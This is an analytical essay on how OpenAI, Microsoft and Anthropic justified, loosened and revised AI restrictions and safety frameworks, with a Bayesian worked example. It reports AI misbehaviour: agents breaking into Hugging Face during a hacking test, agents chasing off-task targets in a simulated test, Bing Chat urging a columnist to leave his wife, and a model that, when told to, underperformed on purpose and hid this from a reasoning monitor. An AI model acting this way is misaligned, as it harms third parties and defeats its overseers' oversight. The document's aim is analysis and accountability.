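Another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, includes OpenAI's list of risks. A chatbot might give false information in a medical emergency, encourage prejudice or violence, or distress someone by encouraging self-harm. One developer objected that none of this explained the ban on romantic chat, which the developer thought was "just to avoid bad PR". Another had tested a GPT-3 chatbot without filters, which said that using certain racist words was not racist. An answer like that can both hurt people and embarrass OpenAI, so the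 safety and PR explanations are compatible.

The rules led to the end of Project December, a service that game designer Jason Rohrer had built in 2020 using a borrowed test login. It offered ready-made chatbots, including a friendly one named Samantha, and let people create their own. Joshua Barbeau used it to imitate his dead fiancée, and the story became widely known in July 2021. OECD's *AI Chatbot Mimics Deceased Fiancée, Raising Ethical and Misinformation Concerns* (2021) recorded no direct harm but noted the potential for impersonation.

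When Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, the company raised concerns about users creating racist or sexual chatbots. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that Rohrer refused OpenAI's terms, which included an automated monitoring tool, and that the company then began to cut him off. The headline is misleading because the whole service lost GPT-3, not only the memorial chatbot. OpenAI did not respond to The Register, which first reported the dispute, so the public account of the terms comes mostly from Rohrer.

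Rohrer argued that his users were consenting adults and that a conversation with a chatbot was as private as any could be. That is a reasonable objection to monitoring, but OpenAI was worried about what a chatbot might tell a vulnerable person, and privacy would make that harder to notice.

GPT-3 was also a poor conversationalist without help. Rohrer told the podcast DevNews that the model tended to drift off course, repeat itself and write the user's next line, so he had written code to stop this. The model was also expensive. Rohrer recalled paying about 6 cents per thousand words, including the words he sent, and a chatbot must receive the earlier conversation again before each reply. If each exchange adds 50 words, the fortieth reply alone costs about 12 cents. But cost probably doesn't explain OpenAI's rule, because the developers paid it.

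In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for GPT-3 and credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free content filter. It also banned some content, such as adult material, and attributed the ban to a capability limit, because its system could not "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". It said it planned to allow acceptable uses as the system improved.

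OpenAI stopped reviewing applications a year later. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) shows that from October 25, 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. On November 9, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would instead monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that would talk about almost anything.

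The technology had changed in the meantime. Using reinforcement learning from human feedback, OpenAI had people rank a model's answers, trained a second model to predict their preferences, and used its predictions to train ChatGPT. In the launch post, which VentureBeat quoted, OpenAI said that lessons from GPT-3 had informed ChatGPT's safeguards, and credited this training with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful answers. ChatGPT could also refuse inappropriate requests, and a separate classifier warned about or blocked some unsafe content.

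OpenAI said what had improved, but it did not connect the improvement to its old rule or explain why open-ended chat had become acceptable. It also admitted at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers or followed harmful instructions, both risks it had previously listed for developers.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI could monitor and retrain its own chatbot more easily than it could supervise thousands of other people's. But developers' requests also passed through OpenAI's servers, and Gadgets 360 (2021) reported Rohrer's accusation that the company was searching all prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing the accounts that used it. If so, OpenAI could already inspect conversations in 2021, although finding a name is far easier than recognising when a conversation is harming someone.

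OpenAI may not have thought of ChatGPT as a major change of policy. Willison (2025) reports that Altman called it an early demo and a research release, and quotes co-founder Greg Brockman as saying, "None of us were that enamored by it." If OpenAI expected a modest experiment, it had less reason to explain how ChatGPT differed from what it had forbidden others to do. OpenAI also gained far more from its own chatbot than it would have from Rohrer's, so commercial interest remains a plausible part of the explanation.

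OpenAI replaced its limit on open-ended chat with rules about what a chatbot may say. *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) described guidelines from February 2023 under which ChatGPT should refuse to write pornography but could discuss a subject like racism by setting out different people's views. This narrower control depends on a model that can reliably refuse some requests, which GPT-3 in its original form could not do.

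OpenAI had also been partly wrong about the danger. Eight months before ending the reviews, it wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse of its models often took different forms from those it had feared most. That was a good reason to revise the rules.

The ban on adult content lasted much longer. When OpenAI shelved its plan for erotic chat in 2026, its filters were no longer the only problem. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* reported that investors doubted the revenue was worth the risk to the company's reputation. The developer in the forum who had blamed bad publicity was at least partly right about 2026, but this doesn't prove the same about 2021.

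### Bing Chat's short conversations

Microsoft began a limited preview of a chatbot in its search engine Bing on February 7, 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which its replies became hostile or emotional. In a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, it wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

On February 15, Microsoft acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or answer in a tone the company had not intended. Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said very long sessions could confuse the underlying model.

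The explanation is technically plausible. A language model continues the text it is given, which in a long session includes its own earlier replies. Rohrer had described the same problem with GPT-3, saying that once the model had repeated itself a few times, the most likely continuation was more repetition. Starting a new session removes the odd replies and so breaks the pattern.

That supports a limit on session length, but not the daily limit. Someone could have ten sessions of five turns in a day without confusing the model. The daily limit may have saved computing power, or made it more tedious to provoke the chatbot for hours. Microsoft said only that most people wouldn't notice the limits, because few conversations were long enough to reach them.

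On February 21, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and said it intended to bring back longer chats. The limits rose to 15 and 150 in mid-March, and to 30 and 300 in early June. By then a session could run to twice as many turns as those in which Microsoft had first reported trouble.

The company did not publish how often sessions of different lengths went wrong, before or after the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much it loosened the limits because the chatbot behaved better and how much because it had become more tolerant of odd answers. It did loosen them in small steps, which is consistent with testing each change before making the next.

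In early March, Microsoft also let users choose between creative, balanced and precise answers. This gave them some control over the chatbot's tone, while Microsoft kept control over session length. The division is sensible, because users can judge which tone they like but can't tell when the model is about to produce confused answers.

Microsoft openly identified the capability limit when it imposed the restriction. It had not promised that the restriction would last, so critics cannot fairly accuse it of breaking a principle by loosening it. They could more fairly ask why Microsoft had not found the problem before the preview. Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically produce such long conversations.

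### Medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to remind people more often that they were not doctors. The reminder is a weak restriction, since the user still gets the answer, but it has a similar history. In its 2023 rules for developers, OpenAI required consumer health products to carry a disclaimer. The reason it gave was a capability limit, that it had not tuned its models to provide medical information.

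In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often the models themselves gave such reminders. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for, covering symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, each with a simple question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They submitted every item to each model three times between February and April 2025, and grouped the models by release year.

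A disclaimer counted only if the model explicitly said it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count. On the written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate varied widely by subject. It gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about medication. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included one in 57.2% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. But all the 2025 models were at or below 2.1%, so no single company accounts for the decline on written questions.

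Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate for medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost none, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin pictures. A simple average of the four models is about 10%, which is roughly half the 2023 figure but far above 1.05%.

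Sharma and colleagues also found that models which interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. This does not show that developers removed disclaimers because accuracy improved. Newer models are generally more accurate, so anything else that reduced disclaimers over the same years would produce a similar correlation. For example, developers might have trained models to give shorter, more confident answers because users preferred them, and unintentionally removed the disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues say they could not identify the cause because the companies do not publish how these features work.

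In July 2025, MIT Technology Review asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they had reduced disclaimers on purpose, and both declined to say. OpenAI pointed to its terms of service, and Anthropic said it trained Claude to be cautious about medical claims.

Other studies show how much the result depends on what researchers count. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 questions from real patients to four models in July 2025 and counted referrals to a doctor as well as disclaimers. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the person should consult a professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, told people explicitly or urgently to seek care in 89% of its answers. All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent cases.

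The questions also differed, because Reis and colleagues chose people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone about them. A sensible answer to them usually includes a referral. Because the study tested only current models, it also can't show whether referrals became more common as disclaimers declined.

Results for images vary even more. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, GPT-4o gave an explicit disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues had found 11.7% or less for three versions of the same model on mammograms. A study of low back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, found disclaimers in 82.8% of newer models' answers to written questions but only 28% of their answers about images. Sharma and colleagues used one method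 for every model, so the decline they measured is informative, but their 0.97% can't be taken as the share of all medical answers that carry a warning.

Meanwhile, OpenAI presented GPT-5 in August 2025 as its best model yet for health questions, and in January 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records. It still says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a warning on a product page is easier to overlook than one in the answer itself.

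OpenAI has also narrowed its rule on medical advice. The October 2025 version of its *Usage Policies* prohibited providing tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional was involved. In the version in force since November 20, 2026, the rule applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give others such advice. In its changelog, OpenAI mentions clearer requirements for high-stakes uses but does not explain this change.

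Greater accuracy is a good reason for fewer warnings, but not a sufficient one. Suppose a chatbot gets 30% of 1,000 medical answers wrong and its users check 80% of all answers with a doctor. They will rely on 60 wrong answers. If the error rate falls to 10% but users trust the chatbot more and check only 10% of answers, they will rely on 90 wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they show that a more accurate chatbot can mislead its users more often if they check its answers less.

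A warning that appears everywhere may not help much either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether disclaimers were more common in cases where the models gave more potentially harmful answers. For DeepSeek R1 there was almost no relationship, so its users could not have recognised a risky answer by its disclaimer.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer is better supported than including one every time. Accuracy gains probably justify dropping a stock disclaimer from an answer about a mild cold, but they don't justify leaving out a warning when a mistake could delay emergency care. To show that they had reduced disclaimers responsibly, developers would need to publish how often people act on wrong answers with and without a warning.

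### The four histories compared

| | Reason given | Obstacle | Outcome | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | People might use it for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | Little knowledge of actual misuse, and no reliable detector | Lifted in stages over nine months, with published evidence; detection was still unreliable | Detailed: little visible misuse, a small gain in credibility over the previous version, and replication by others |
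| GPT-3 chatbot rules, 2020–22 | Open-ended chat invites misuse and may harm users | The model could not reliably refuse requests, and filters were weak | Replaced by monitoring and rules about content; the ban on erotica stayed | Partial: OpenAI described better training and safeguards but did not say why open-ended chat had become acceptable |
| Bing Chat limits, 2023 | Long sessions confused the model | Unstable behaviour in sessions of 15 or more questions | Loosened from 5 to 30 turns per session in under four months; users got a choice of tone | Partial: Microsoft announced each new limit but no failure rates |
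| Medical disclaimers, 2022–25 | AI is not a doctor, and OpenAI had not tuned its models for medicine | Inaccurate answers | Explicit disclaimers became much rarer in one study; referrals to doctors were common in another | None for the decline; OpenAI and Anthropic would not say whether it was deliberate |

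## Check promises that were made before the capability existed

The restrictions on GPT-2, GPT-3 and Bing Chat covered products that already worked. Developers also promise not to release or train systems more dangerous than any they have built so far, and they give up nothing by doing so until they can build such a system. A company whose drone can lift two kilograms loses no business by promising never to carry fifty. Outsiders can't tell whether it meant the promise until it has a drone that can lift fifty and a customer who wants to buy it.

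Developers make most such promises in safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI acknowledged in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. Its early models had stayed within the rules because their capabilities were limited. OpenAI was relying on an inability argument and had not yet had to give up much to keep its promises.

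When a developer changes a promise it made before the capability existed, an outsider should check how close its models were to the threshold at the time, whether it announced the change, and what the old and new wording would each have required for a particular model. A change made years before a release probably reflects new knowledge, while one made weeks before may reflect the difficulty of keeping the promise. But a late change can also reflect new knowledge, because a company learns most about a danger when it first has a model that poses it.

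### OpenAI's medium rule

OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on December 18, 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would rate each model's capabilities both without safeguards and with them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. The company still repeated this rule in its system cards in January 2025.

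OpenAI called its definitions of the levels "speculative" and said it would refine them. It also described a hypothetical case in which staff forecast that a model would become critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI would then stop training the model until safeguards brought the rating down to high, and an outside auditor would confirm this before the model reached the critical level.

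### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI announced the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) and included a list of changes with the new text. It dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. It could now deploy a model rated High if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

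OpenAI also stopped rating models with their safeguards in place. Under the old method, it would have repeated the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed. The criticism is reasonable, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may score badly on such a test and still answer them after a jailbreak. OpenAI instead planned to list the ways harm could happen, match each to particular safeguards, and test how well those safeguards worked.

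But OpenAI had at least described what "medium" meant, whereas it did not say how small a risk had to be to count as sufficiently minimized. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on that, and the company's leaders decide. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objected at the time that the policy wasn't "much of a commitment" because it generally set no level of assurance for the safeguards.

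The new wording looked stricter for models rated Critical, because OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. But OpenAI would write that standard itself, so it could end the halt as soon as it finished writing. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

OpenAI also changed the definition of Critical in cybersecurity. In 2023, a model qualified if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. From 2025, it was enough to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The new threshold was easier to reach, so a company that only wanted looser rules would have had no reason to adopt it.

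OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is harder to defend. In 2023, it defined a model as critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2025, it removed the whole category, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that society as a whole had to deal with much of the problem. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed to the old critical definition. A model that met it could presumably cause severe harm. OpenAI's models had already reached medium for persuasion, the highest level the old rule let it deploy.

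OpenAI made these changes in April 2025, as its models were approaching a threshold. It said openly that month that it needed better rules for safeguards because it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. GPT-6 Astra, the model that later powered OpenAI's dots, was not involved. But on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days.

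OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. OpenAI reported these figures itself, but if they are roughly right, keeping the promise had come to require substantial computing power and delays to training.

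It is debatable whether OpenAI kept to the 2025 wording, since it paused only part of Astra's development. The new security requirements could count as the missing standard, which would let any work that met them continue, and the framework did not require OpenAI to publish that standard first. But outsiders had been told to expect a revised framework before the first Critical model, and on August 18 OpenAI still said it "will evolve" the policy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a rewrite.

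OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical, still using the 2025 definition, and said its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for this checking. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

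The rating is evidence of good faith. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without guidance, and it built working exploits for both. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A company looking for a way around its own rule could have cited those results to rate the model only High.

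OpenAI released Astra with several layers of safeguards:

- Refusals: Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyberattack requests disguised by jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Classifiers: these check conversations and can block an answer while Astra is writing it.
- Vetted access: with the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit. For approved defenders, it completed 92%.
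- Monitoring: another system reads Astra's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and can pause a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions.

Four outside organisations tried to break the safeguards against misuse and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The monitoring is less certain to prevent harm, because it runs while Astra is working and may intervene only after harm has occurred. It also can't automatically pause some requests from software developers.

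OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hiding what it was doing. Testers told both models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this in their written reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra did this only when instructed, but the finding matters for any promise tied to a capability threshold, because a developer may not find out that a model has crossed the threshold if the model can hide its abilities.

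On November 18, eleven weeks after the release, OpenAI published a fuller set of rules for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, automatically stops work if a model gets online, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

### Would the 2023 rule have stopped Astra?

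Astra's Critical rating does not show that OpenAI broke its promise under the medium rule by releasing the model. The rule applied to a model's rating with safeguards, and Critical is Astra's rating without them.

Under the 2023 definitions, a model rated medium could speed up an attacker's work, for instance by more than halving the time needed for key tasks. One rated high could develop valuable exploits against hardened targets by itself. The version of Astra that most people can use rarely completes even a proof-of-concept exploit, so it might have qualified as medium. The version for approved defenders almost certainly would not have qualified on its abilities alone, but OpenAI had noted in 2023 that limiting a model to trusted parties might count as a safeguard, so the release might have been allowed. Outsiders can't tell because OpenAI no longer publishes a rating that accounts for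 safeguards, which is the clearest loss from the 2025 revision.

The 2023 rule on development would have been harder to satisfy. OpenAI had promised to have safeguards in place by the time a model reached the critical level. In 2026 it found that Astra might already have reached that level, and then strengthened its security. Its hypothetical example had assumed six months' warning, but the actual warning was a few days of test results.

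OpenAI had also said in 2023 that it would need dependable evidence that a critical model would not start dangerous tasks without being told to. It has some evidence from a simulated hacking test with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

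### Anthropic's promise to write the next rule first

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 covered Anthropic's existing models, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had not yet written ASL-4, but it saw that a company might write its rules too late, so it promised to write ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3.

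The timing of a promise matters because a company that writes a rule for a model already awaiting release has an incentive to write one the model can pass. Anthropic's promise would have committed it to a standard before it knew what it would have to give up to meet it.

Anthropic removed the promise when it revised the policy in October 2024. The removal attracted wide attention only in May 2025, when the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic had released its first ASL-3 model without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic told him that the 2023 version was outdated. It said that since the October revision, the levels had referred to sets of safeguards, and that separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed.

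This was partly an improvement, since a model can be dangerous in biology and harmless in other areas. By March 2025, Anthropic had also described some abilities that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3, such as substantially helping a moderately resourced state to develop biological weapons, but it had not published those safeguards. It therefore kept about half of its original promise, though the new structure did not require it to drop the rest.

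Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with the ASL-3 protections switched on as a precaution. It had not established that the model could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The protections included classifiers that blocked help with such weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic had promised these protections before it had such a model, and it kept the promise even though the evidence was still uncertain.

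Anthropic had, however, changed part of the promise eight days earlier. The revised security standard no longer required it to be able to stop employees from stealing the weights if they already had access to systems that process them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that the company had quietly weakened its requirements. Such insiders are among the hardest people to stop, so Anthropic may have realised that it could not honestly claim to meet the old standard. If so, it dealt with a capability limit by changing the rule, and the timing strongly suggests that the coming release was a factor.

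### The 2026 revision

Anthropic's central commitment in its 2023 policy was to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In February 2026, it replaced this with a weaker commitment. TIME reported that the company would now consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic separately listed the stronger precautions it thought the whole industry should take. In return, it promised to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks from its models.

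Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that its early thresholds had proved hard to measure, and that a single company probably could not achieve the strongest security without government help.

The measurement problem is real, and METR later struggled to find an upper limit for Mythos 5. But the problem also explains the timing in a way less flattering to Anthropic. Earlier that month, Anthropic had admitted in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the next thresholds. Under the old policy, that uncertainty could soon have forced the company to apply protections it did not have.

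Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed line, danger can grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

The new policy does not seem to have made Anthropic careless. Two months later, it withheld Mythos Preview although the policy did not require this. METR could also criticise its risk reports because the company had agreed to write them. But Anthropic can reverse a voluntary decision without breaking a promise.

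### Rivals who made no promise

Both companies allowed for the possibility that a less careful competitor would get ahead. Kaplan's argument has force, because if one developer pauses, it may simply lose customers and influence to another with worse safeguards. But this was equally true in 2023. Rivals had not signed Anthropic's policy then either, and people who praised the company for its promise could reasonably have assumed that it had taken this into account.

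Anthropic had included an exception, which widened with each major version. In 2023, it covered an extreme emergency in which a reckless developer threatened imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have consulted governments before using it. From October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. By 2026, the exception covered ordinary competition.

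OpenAI's own exception, written in 2025, is narrower. OpenAI may lower its safeguards after confirming that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. An outsider could check at least the public acknowledgement. OpenAI did not invoke this exception when it announced Astra.

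California's SB 53 forbids large developers from misstating whether they follow their own frameworks. This gives them another reason to prefer loose wording, because a precise promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach as new legal requirements took effect.

A developer that revises a promise as its models near the threshold could remove much of the suspicion by publishing what the old promise would have required of its next model. Neither company did this for the changes below.

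| Change | How near was the threshold? | Announced? | Weaker or different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: no more ratings with safeguards | Three months before its first release at High | Yes, with a list of changes | Different: closer study of each safeguard, but no stated level that outsiders can check |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion removed | Models were already at medium, the old limit for release | Yes | Weaker, though its ban on political campaigning remained |
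| OpenAI, August 2026: only part of Astra's development halted | The model had probably already crossed it | Yes, but without a revised framework | Weaker than a full halt; stronger protection than any earlier OpenAI model had |
| Anthropic, October 2024: no promise to define ASL-4 first | Seven months before ASL-3 | The revision was; few people noticed the missing promise | Weaker: Anthropic could write the next rule later |
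| Anthropic, May 2025: some insiders excluded from the security standard | Eight days before ASL-3 | Quietly, according to Greenblatt | Weaker in one respect |
| Anthropic, February 2026: commitment to pause replaced | Anthropic was finding the next thresholds harder to rule out | Yes, with reasons | A weaker promise, with more public reporting |

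## Weigh the evidence and avoid the common mistakes

The checks can support conflicting explanations for the same restriction. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its usage caps suggested that the company lacked the computers to sell the model widely, while its choice of partners suggested that it feared cyberattacks. An outsider can use Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a new fact should change the probability of each explanation, to combine such evidence.

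### A worked example with assumed numbers

Consider what would have been enough to stop Anthropic from releasing the model to everyone in April:

- A, capacity alone: Anthropic lacked the computers, and would have released the model if it had had them, whatever the danger.
- B, safety alone: Anthropic had enough computers, but the danger would have stopped it.
- C, either: the shortage would have stopped the release even if the model had been harmless, and the danger would have stopped it even with plenty of computers.

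The missing safeguard counts as part of the safety reason, since a harmless model would not have needed one.

Every number in this example is an assumption chosen to show the method. Suppose a reader starts with prior probabilities of 0.3 for capacity alone, 0.3 for safety alone and 0.4 for either. The reader then learns that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June while it was still rationing capacity.

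If capacity had been the only obstacle, Anthropic would probably have waited for more of it, so the reader gives this fact a likelihood of 0.1. If safety had been the only obstacle, the release would have followed the safeguards even if capacity was scarce, so the reader gives it 0.6. If either obstacle alone was enough to prevent the release, both had to ease first, so the reader gives it 0.2.

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.03, 0.18 and 0.08. Dividing each by their total, 0.29, makes them add up to 1 and gives new probabilities of about 0.10, 0.62 and 0.28.

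The reader also knows that Fable 5 cost 60% less than Mythos Preview. A company short of computers would have been waiting for a cheaper model, so the reader gives the lower price a likelihood of 0.5 under capacity alone, 0.2 under safety alone and 0.3 under either.

| All numbers assumed | A: capacity alone | B: safety alone | C: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood of a public release while capacity was rationed | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
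| Probability after the release | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Likelihood of a 60% price cut at the same time | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probability after both facts | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The danger would have been enough to stop the release under both B and C, so the reader's probability that it was enough has risen from 0.70 to 0.80. The shortage would have been enough under both A and C, and the probability that it was enough has fallen from 0.70 to 0.52.

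A sceptic would choose other numbers. Anthropic was preparing a share offering when it released Fable 5, so the sceptic thinks it had a strong reason to launch even with too few computers. The sceptic starts with probabilities of 0.5 for capacity alone, 0.1 for safety alone and 0.4 for either. In the same order, the sceptic's likelihoods are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 for the release, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 for the price cut. The resulting probabilities are about 0.56, 0.06 and 0.38, so the probability that the danger would have been enough is now only 0.44.

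The two readers disagree about which explanation the evidence favours, as well as how likely each explanation was to begin with. By the first reader's estimates, the two facts together are 2.4 times as likely if safety alone explains the limit as they are if capacity alone does. By the sceptic's estimates, they are 1.8 times as likely if capacity alone explains it. More facts of this kind would move the readers' conclusions further apart.

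The two readers need a fact that both would interpret in roughly the same way. The best candidate is that Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone but restricted Mythos 5, the same model at the same price with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Suppose both readers give this a likelihood of 0.2 if capacity alone was the reason, since Anthropic might have started to take the danger seriously only after April, and 0.7 under each of the other explanations. The sceptic's probability that the danger would have been enough rises from 0.44 to 0.73, and the first reader's rises from 0.80 to 0.93. They still disagree about whether the shortage would have been enough, which the sceptic puts at 0.90 and the first reader at 0.44, and only Anthropic has the figures that could settle it.

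The arithmetic is also flawed. Multiplying the likelihoods of two facts is correct only if, under each hypothesis, learning one fact would not change the probability of the other. But using less computing power per request makes a model cheaper to run, so the change that allowed the price cut may also have made the release possible.

In the extreme case, a company held back by capacity could release the model only because it had become cheaper to run. Every such release would come with a price cut, so the probability of both facts would equal the probability of the release. For the first reader, that is 0.1 under capacity alone and 0.2 under either, instead of the 0.05 and 0.06 that multiplying gave. It stays at 0.12 under safety alone. After both facts, the first reader's probabilities become about 0.21 for capacity alone, 0.25 for safety alone and 0.55 for either.

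The probability of safety alone has dropped from 0.48 to 0.25 without any new evidence. The probability that the danger would have been enough has barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79, but the probability that the shortage would have been enough has risen from 0.52 to 0.75. The first reader can therefore keep the conclusion about safety but should not conclude that capacity mattered less than it had seemed.

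### Five common mistakes

People often mistake mixed reasons for deceit. In the example, that means concluding "capacity alone" when the answer is "either". If either reason would have been enough, a developer that mentions only safety has given a true but incomplete explanation. It deceives people if it denies the other reason or lets customers believe that safety is all they are waiting for.

*Kayfable* (Alberto, 2026) comes close to this mistake. Three days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 to comply with the government's export controls, it argued that the company was making the dispute worse for its own gain. It claimed that Anthropic could pose as the underdog, that its warnings about dangerous AI would seem confirmed, and that it would save scarce computing power while the model was off. Anthropic may have benefited in these ways, but the government ordered the restriction, and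 Anthropic restored the model the day after the controls ended, so it does not seem to have prolonged the shutdown to save computing power.

Alberto's theory is also hard to test. Alberto explains the withholding of Mythos Preview as a bid for the government's attention, and the resistance over Fable 5 as a bid for sympathy. If a theory would have predicted caution and defiance equally well, neither is evidence for it. Alberto calls Anthropic's staff "principled people" who want to control who gets to use powerful AI, and does not claim that they are faking.

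Hindsight can also mislead outsiders, who should judge a restriction by what the developer could have known at the time. This is easier if they wrote down their own expectations then. Anthropic had safeguards it was willing to rely on by June, but that does not show that it could have released the model safely in April. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, the most recent example of a public release was Meta's failed Galactica demonstration, so ChatGPT's success is not good evidence that Google was timid to hold back LaMDA.

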